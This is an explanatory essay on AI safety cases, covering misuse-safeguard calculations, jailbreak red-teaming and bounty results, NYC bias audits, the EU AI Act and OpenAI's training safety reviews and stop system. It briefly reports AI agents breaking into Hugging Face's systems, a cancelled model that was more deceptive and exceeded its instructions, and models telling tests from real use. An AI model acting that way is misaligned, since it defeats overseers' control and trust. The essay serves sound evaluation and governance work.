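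Lee and colleagues explain why safety cases from aviation don't transfer easily to AI. Aircraft engineers design a part to a specification and know most of the ways it can fail, but AI developers discover many of a model's capabilities after training it. A company that builds on another firm's model may not control when that model changes and the company has to restart its tests.

### A case for misuse safeguards, step by step

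*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that the expected harm added by an assistant does not exceed a threshold, *T*. The example concerns novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who try to cause a large-scale disaster.

The developer first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to know. A red team then tries to get the model to answer them, using any wording and any jailbreak its members can invent, find online or buy. The developer records how long each person takes and grades every answer against what the model would say without safeguards.

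Real bans would interrupt the test, so the developer just tells attackers when it would have banned them and adds the time they would have needed to replace their accounts to the time they spent. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If an attacker gets ten answers in 40 hours but would have lost five accounts, and each replacement takes 20 hours, the estimated effort is 140 hours.

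The developer then converts effort into harm. Let *a* be the number of attempts per year, *D* the expected damage from a successful one, and *p*(*t*) the probability that someone who spends time *t* succeeds. The expected harm per year is

*a* × *D* × (the average of *p*(*t*) over the time people are willing to spend)

Safeguards affect *p*(*t*) by making the same progress take longer. Suppose there are ten attempts a year and each success kills 1,000 people. Suppose also that safeguards add two months of jailbreaking to every month of work that would be needed with an unprotected assistant. Someone who persists for a year then gets only as far as they would in four months without the safeguards.

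| Time spent | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success with no safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 5% | 1.4% |
| Average | | 0.13% | 0.86% | 0.17% |
| Expected deaths per year | | 13 | 86 | 17 |

The assistant adds 73 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 4 with them. If *T* is 10, the developer may release only the version with safeguards.

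That conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. With 30 attempts a year instead of 10, the protected assistant would add 12 deaths and exceed the threshold. The developer can measure how long a red team takes, but has to rely on expert judgement for the number of attempts, the damage and the time people are willing to spend. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but consider it more helpful than no model. They recommend cautious estimates, but warn that excessive caution would cause false alarms and burden developers.

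The case must also hold after release, when many more people look for jailbreaks. The red team therefore keeps working, and the developer promises to improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the forecast harm approaches *T*. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, one that works on any request. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices needed time to use the jailbreak. The argument fails if an attack takes only a few days, a problem the researchers leave open.

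Some of the case's supporting claims concern the red team's skill and motives. The team must be more skilled than the average novice attacker, and its members should earn bonuses for breaking the safeguards and own no shares in the company. Other claims limit the scope by excluding experts and governments from the calculation. The developer must argue separately that nobody will steal the model or remove its safeguards.

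### How deployed safeguards have held up

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed results on filters that a company uses in practice. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two filters, one for prompts and one for answers, using examples that a language model generated from written rules. They offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a single jailbreak that made a protected model answer ten forbidden questions. The 183 people who tried spent an estimated 3,000 hours in total, and none succeeded, but this prototype refused far too many harmless requests.

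The team then built a more practical version, which reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and required 23.7% more computation. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack it with questions about chemical weapons. Over about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

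*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that uses less compute, in which a small filter screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, no attacker got the protected model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model.

Independent testers have found weaknesses too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. However, its experts needed more than 7 hours to find one for biological misuse in one model, compared with about 10 minutes in a model released six months earlier. Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, later automated the search and found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's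 classifiers and GPT-5's prompt filter. Their method is flagged many times before it succeeds, so a developer who monitors whole accounts has a chance to stop it. This supports Clymer and colleagues' emphasis on bans.

Developers also publish average refusal rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), the model responded harmlessly to over 98% of plainly harmful requests. Such averages are a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do.

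### What hours of failed attack can support

If hours of attack were independent random samples, 3,000 hours without a success would put the success rate below about one per 1,000 hours, by the rule of three. A thousand people who each spent ten hours a week attacking the system could still succeed up to about ten times a week between them.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) studied this problem for aircraft in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. The most critical systems on a passenger aircraft are supposed to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so a thousand copies running at once would need about 114 years to accumulate that much operating time.

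They also calculated how much a clean record should reassure someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After *t* hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another *s* hours is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

Judged on that record alone, a filter that has withstood 3,000 hours of attack has an even chance of withstanding another 3,000 and about a 1% chance of withstanding another 300,000. To be 99% sure about the next 3,000 hours, its developer would need 297,000 hours without a failure. Better evidence about how the system works can justify more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no available combination of evidence came close to supporting a claim that complex software would fail only once in a billion hours.

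The formula assumes a constant failure rate, which is too optimistic for misuse because attackers learn from one another. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks adapted to 12 published defences, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

Hours of failed attacks are still useful evidence of how much effort it takes to break a model. If skilled and well-paid people needed 7 hours to break one model and 10 minutes to break another, a novice will probably find the first harder too. Clymer and colleagues use red-team results this way, to estimate how much safeguards slow attackers down. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, however, the effort for everyone else falls to almost nothing.

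### What New York's bias audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers may use it only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. This is demographic parity expressed as a ratio. The auditor must compare sexes, ethnic groups and combinations of the two, as in this invented example:

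| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 500 | 150 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 400 | 108 | 27% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 200 | 54 | 27% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 100 | 18 | 18% | 0.60 |

The ratio is 0.86 for women as a whole and 0.84 for Black applicants as a whole. Both exceed 0.8, a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines, and only results broken down by race and sex together show how badly Black women do. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer who publishes a ratio of 0.60 has complied with it, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

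The law doesn't require a margin of error either. With 100 applicants, the selection rate for Black women could plausibly be from about 10% to 26%, which would put the ratio between 0.35 and 0.85. An auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

If the software produces scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women do, for a perfect ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants, and 160 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25. Even an honest audit would miss this disparity because it checks only the split at the median.

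Compliance has also been poor. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. An employer without one may have broken the law or decided that its software isn't covered, and outsiders usually can't tell which. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while his own auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

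An audit can serve as evidence in a safety case about bias, but someone must still choose the claim it is meant to support. Lee and colleagues point out that people often judge AI systems against an existing process because there is no agreed correct answer. If an employer's software has an impact ratio of 0.85 and its recruiters have a ratio of 0.75, the employer has a reason to prefer the software, but the comparison doesn't establish that the software treats applicants fairly.

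### What the EU asks of developers

The European Union's AI Act requires more than New York does, but most of its rules on bias do not yet apply. They cover systems the Act classifies as high-risk, including those for hiring and credit scoring. Under Article 10, developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and take appropriate measures to prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers may process sensitive information such as ethnicity only when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The article does not set a maximum difference between groups.

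Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires developers to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means uses outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. For example, an employer might buy software to sort job applications and use it to decide whom to dismiss. Developers must reduce the risks to an acceptable level, but the Act leaves much of the judgement about what is acceptable to them. They must also test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance.

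These duties were to begin in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Separate EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers must test these models against attack and reduce systemic risks, including help with biological weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both these duties and those under California's law on catastrophic risks. The EU rules require developers to evaluate and mitigate risks, but not to prove that a model is safe.

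### Where official reports place guarantees

More than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries contributed to the *Singapore Consensus* of 2025. It treats proofs and quantitative bounds as research goals, alongside better evaluation and ways to monitor systems after release. Until such bounds exist for the most capable models, it recommends defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection that would all have to fail before harm occurs.

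The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, is more pessimistic about present evidence. It finds that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how systems behave in use, that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that skilled attackers can often get past current safeguards. Both documents support layered protection, which helps less if the layers miss the same problems.

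OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on those failures. A safety case based on the old tests would have included the false claim that they represented real use.

### OpenAI's call for safety cases before training continues

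OpenAI proposed a stricter rule on 28 September 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and its own staff had twice paused training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any developer continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

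Each case would cover how the training discourages unwanted behaviour and how the developer contains the model and monitors its actions. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜淑情, describes a review in which a colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a head of research then examine the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alarm, the run stops automatically.

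OpenAI has put parts of this plan into practice. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* (2026), a report in Russian, describes software that stops a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Any research task that uses a model as an agent needs an approved safety justification, and if the software fails, it blocks all requests to the models. Formal verification could cover rules like these, but not the judgement that a justification is good enough to approve.

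The proposal concerns models that misbehave during training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the proposal does not cover deployment, when customers misuse a model or an employer relies on its biased recommendations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later described safety reviews before both internal and public release.

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. Apollo Research, one of the four, will place six people in the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they lack the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's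 chief executive, had promised.

OpenAI has also called for mandatory national safety requirements (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Its leaders later proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set capability level. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). For now, OpenAI writes its own safety cases and its managers hold the vetoes.

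### Graded assurance and weak evidence

Graded assurance means demanding stronger evidence when a failure could do more harm. In aviation, the DO-178C standard sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could destroy an aircraft, but only 26 for software whose failure would have minor effects. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly focuses on severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

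The best argument for this approach is that people have to make decisions before proofs exist. Banning every unproven system would rule out all large language models, including those that help doctors or find security flaws, while accepting any system would leave nobody responsible for checking. A written case at least lets a critic attack a particular assumption, such as ten attempts a year. A review can also stop a release, as when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after finding in tests that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions.

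Critics answer that a safety case can make weak evidence look respectable. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe, and had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. A better safety case would probably have exposed the danger that caused the fire.

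*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, because they couldn't have written it otherwise. Now a language model can produce a coherent case that nobody understands, and developers are under pressure to decide quickly. The paper proposes that whoever approves a system also show that they can explain the case, predict what the system will do and say what would change their mind. The researchers have devised tests for this but have not yet tried them on anyone.

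Barrett and colleagues also note that developers don't give customers safety cases for their general-purpose models. A hospital or employer that builds a product on such a model therefore has to argue that the product is safe without seeing the safety case for the model, which is the product's most important part.

The objection to graded assurance is stronger for some uses than others. An employer can correct a poor bias audit with more data and compensate applicants it wrongly rejected, so acting on imperfect evidence is often reasonable if someone keeps checking. Where one successful misuse could kill thousands of people, a developer needs much stronger evidence before release than a few thousand hours of failed attacks. It can still restrict the dangerous capability to a small group of vetted users, which requires a weaker safety claim than a public release.
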